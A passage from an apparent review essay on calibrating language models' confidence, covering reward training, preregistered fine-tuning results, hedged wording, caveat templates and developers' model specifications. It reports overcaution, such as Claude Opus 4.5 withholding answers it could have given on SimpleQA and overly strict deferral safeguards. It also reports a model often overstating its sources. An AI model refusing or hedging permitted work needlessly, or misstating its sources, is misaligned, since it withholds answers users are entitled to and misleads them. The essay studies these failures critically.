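| RLCR, without written analysis of uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 113 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. Most of the extra tokens were text about the model's uncertainty, and much of the benefit remained without that text. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But an error of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore describes the reward as encouraging calibration but not guaranteeing it.

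### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Later results differ on how much RLCR reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B with each reward and found that RLCR reduced accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 40.0% to 32.8%, a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy fell by less than one point, from 57.4% to 56.5%, when both models had to state their confidence. On two sets of coding problems, accuracy with RLCR was 3 and 5 points lower than that of a model that didn't have to state its confidence.

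The paper's own method rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, so a badly chosen confidence score doesn't reduce the reward for a good solution. It averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics tests. Its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's (0.128 compared with 0.139), so the main benefit was accuracy.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found no such loss with the same base model. RLCR scored 65.3% in mathematics and 44.0% on general questions, compared with 64.2% and 43.9% for right-or-wrong training. A developer should expect little or no loss on average, but hard problems are worth checking separately.

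The more serious difficulty may be getting the training to work at all. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces, and Wang and colleagues found that three models gave values below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If a model nearly always answers "95%", training has few chances to reward "40%" in the cases where it would score higher. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run in which average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps, although the researchers had done little tuning.

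Wang and colleagues therefore first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They collect 50 answers to each question and set a confidence target for each answer, halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. They then train the model on equal numbers of answers at each target, but train it to reproduce the reasoning only from right answers.

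Starting RLCR from this model reduced the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. The extra stage also improved calibration and discrimination with four other reward methods. The drawback is the computation needed to generate the answers and train the model twice.

### A preregistered failure

Cacioli tried the simpler approach of teaching Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own repeated answers were right. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question with that target attached.

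The preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to give 95% confidence on every question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli had to stop there under the rules he had set in advance.

He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from token probabilities. In a control run, he shuffled the confidence targets among the questions and the AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement.

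The rescued model was still poorly calibrated. It almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Because the two groups differ in accuracy, rescaling could correct the stated values to about 22% and 77%. Overall accuracy remained low, at 49.7%. The false answers in the training set can't be the only reason, since accuracy fell just as much when Cacioli left them out. The result comes from one small model and one training run, and needs a new preregistered test.

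### Matching the words to the confidence

Better confidence numbers help ordinary readers only if they change the wording of answers. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write long answers that help readers make good forecasts. Meyer and colleagues describe the aim as uncertainty language that supports later decisions. The model first learned to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model when a simulated reader could use its text to give calibrated answers to related questions.

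The trained model, Llama 2 7B, was significantly better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. It is now a very old model, and a simulated reader may not react to hedges as people do. Rewarding answers that lead such a reader to good forecasts is still a useful idea because it could also preserve caveats, though this use is only a proposal. For example, if the related questions asked about Nevada, an answer that mentioned only the federal rule would lead the reader to a bad forecast and lose reward.

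Prompting a model takes less compute than retraining it. *MetaFaith* used prompts that ask a model to reflect on its confidence and express it in its wording. It reports that faithfulness improved by 61% in the best case, which would raise the usual starting score of about 0.5 to about 0.8. Human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time. Simpler requests to express uncertainty helped much less.

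Wording that matches a model's confidence is still overconfident if that confidence is too high. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore corrects both the confidence and the wording. Its method estimates how confident the original answer sounds to different readers, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling, looks up hedges that express the corrected level, and rewrites the answer with them.

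This puts the correction into the prose, but the rewriting takes more processing and could drop a condition. The developer should count the qualifiers that survive in these rewritten answers, using the same method as for summaries.

### Keeping readings and conditions

Lost readings need a different fix, because no level of certainty is right for a question with several answers. The assistant should ask which reading the user means when the likely readings would lead the user to do different things. The phone question usually meets that test. It doesn't if the user says that everyone on the call has agreed to the recording, because that agreement satisfies the consent rules in Virginia, Nevada and Germany.

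Researchers have tested some of the remedies for lost readings and caveats, but mostly not on caveats:

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ask when a detail is missing | Tested: one trained agent usually decided correctly whether to ask | An extra turn, and readers may check the final answer less |
| Train the model to answer each reading | Tested: complete answers to ambiguous questions became more common on two datasets | Unnecessary answers to clear questions |
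| State which reading the answer assumes | A proposal; its effect on readers is unknown | A few words |
| Reason in prose before filling in a template | Tested for accuracy, much of which it recovered, but not for caveats | More text or a second call |
| Require fields for conditions and strength of evidence | A proposal | Longer answers and possibly invented conditions |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest changes to training, interfaces, the way institutions use models and the handling of incomplete prompts. These proposals are also untested, and the paper only sketches them.

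A template with the required fields might look like this for the phone question:

| Required field | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer | Usually yes, if you are taking part in the call |
| Where this applies | US federal law and most states |
| Where it doesn't | States that require everyone's consent, such as Nevada; Germany |
| Exceptions | Recording in order to commit a crime or a tort |
| Strength of evidence | Clear statutes for calls within one state; conflicting court decisions for calls between states |
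| Detail needed from the user | Where both people are |

A program that shows users only the "Answer" field would hide the conditions, so the two have to appear together. The fields should also accept "none known", because a model asked for the capital of France may otherwise invent an exception to fill them. The developer can check for this by running the template on questions that need no conditions.

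### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The February 2025 version adds that the assistant should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does.

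This ranking contradicts right-or-wrong grading, but it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than the next, and the size of those gaps determines when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −1. A model should then answer confidently when its chance of being right is above 71%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and abstain below 38%. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.9 instead, hedging is never the best choice, although the ranking is the same.

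In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and counts needless caveats among the signs of too much caution.

The February 2025 Model Spec calls for brief, simply formatted replies in conversation and allows headings and lists in longer, more complex work. This guidance covers when a list is suitable but doesn't explain how to keep an answer's conditions in one.

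These documents are evidence only of what the companies want their models to do. In the tests reported earlier, GPT-5.5 rarely declined questions it couldn't answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 often overstated its sources. No test compared the same model with and without the instructions, so we can't tell from these results whether the instructions had an effect. Some of the principles are also ambiguous, so two people could disagree about whether an answer complies.

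### Too much caution

A model can avoid almost every confident error by hedging everything, asking a question every time or refusing to answer. Tests that count only overconfident answers would reward this. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. These numbers are invented:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
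| Right answers with a hedge | 8 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 60% | 21% |
| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | 10% | 14% |

B hedges more of its errors, but its hedged answers are hardly more likely to be wrong than its answers overall, 20% of which are wrong. A tester should therefore report how often a model hedges its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

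Numerical confidence can also be too low. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash in a second call how likely its answers were to be true, it gave an average of 78%, but 91% were right. The same model was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with the answer. A developer who saw only the first answers and trained the model to be more cautious would have made its second-call estimates worse.

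To detect needless clarifying questions, the tester can use clear versions of the ambiguous questions as controls. To check refusals, the tester can ask again and require a best guess. If many of the guesses are right, the model was withholding useful answers, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on SimpleQA. Some of those refusals may still have been sensible, because users may prefer no answer when a wrong one would harm them.

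Safeguards outside the model can also be too strict. Shen used 200 questions per task to look for a confidence level above which a model's error rate was almost certainly below 20%, and sent everything else to a person. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task had such a level. Gemma 3 12B had to send every science question to a person, although it got 89% of them right in the final test. With a limit of 10%, no combination had a suitable level. A larger set of questions would make it easier to show that a model's error rate is below the limit, but it wouldn't help much where confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

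### Will people use a more cautious assistant?

Developers have commercial reasons to prefer confident answers. In the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. A company that removes unjustified certainty may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. Training on human ratings can also build users' preference for confident answers into the model.

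But the preference isn't fixed. Impersonal hedges didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to use the search engine, people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied with their assistant, and the judges in *MetaFaith* mostly preferred the more faithful answers. People who dislike a disclaimer on every answer may accept precise hedges on doubtful claims.

Most of these ratings came from people who hadn't learned whether the answers were right. A developer could ask users to rate each version of an assistant once after reading its answers and again after seeing which were wrong. If users prefer the confident version only before they see the errors, ratings collected immediately after an answer are a poor guide to what users want and a poor signal for training.
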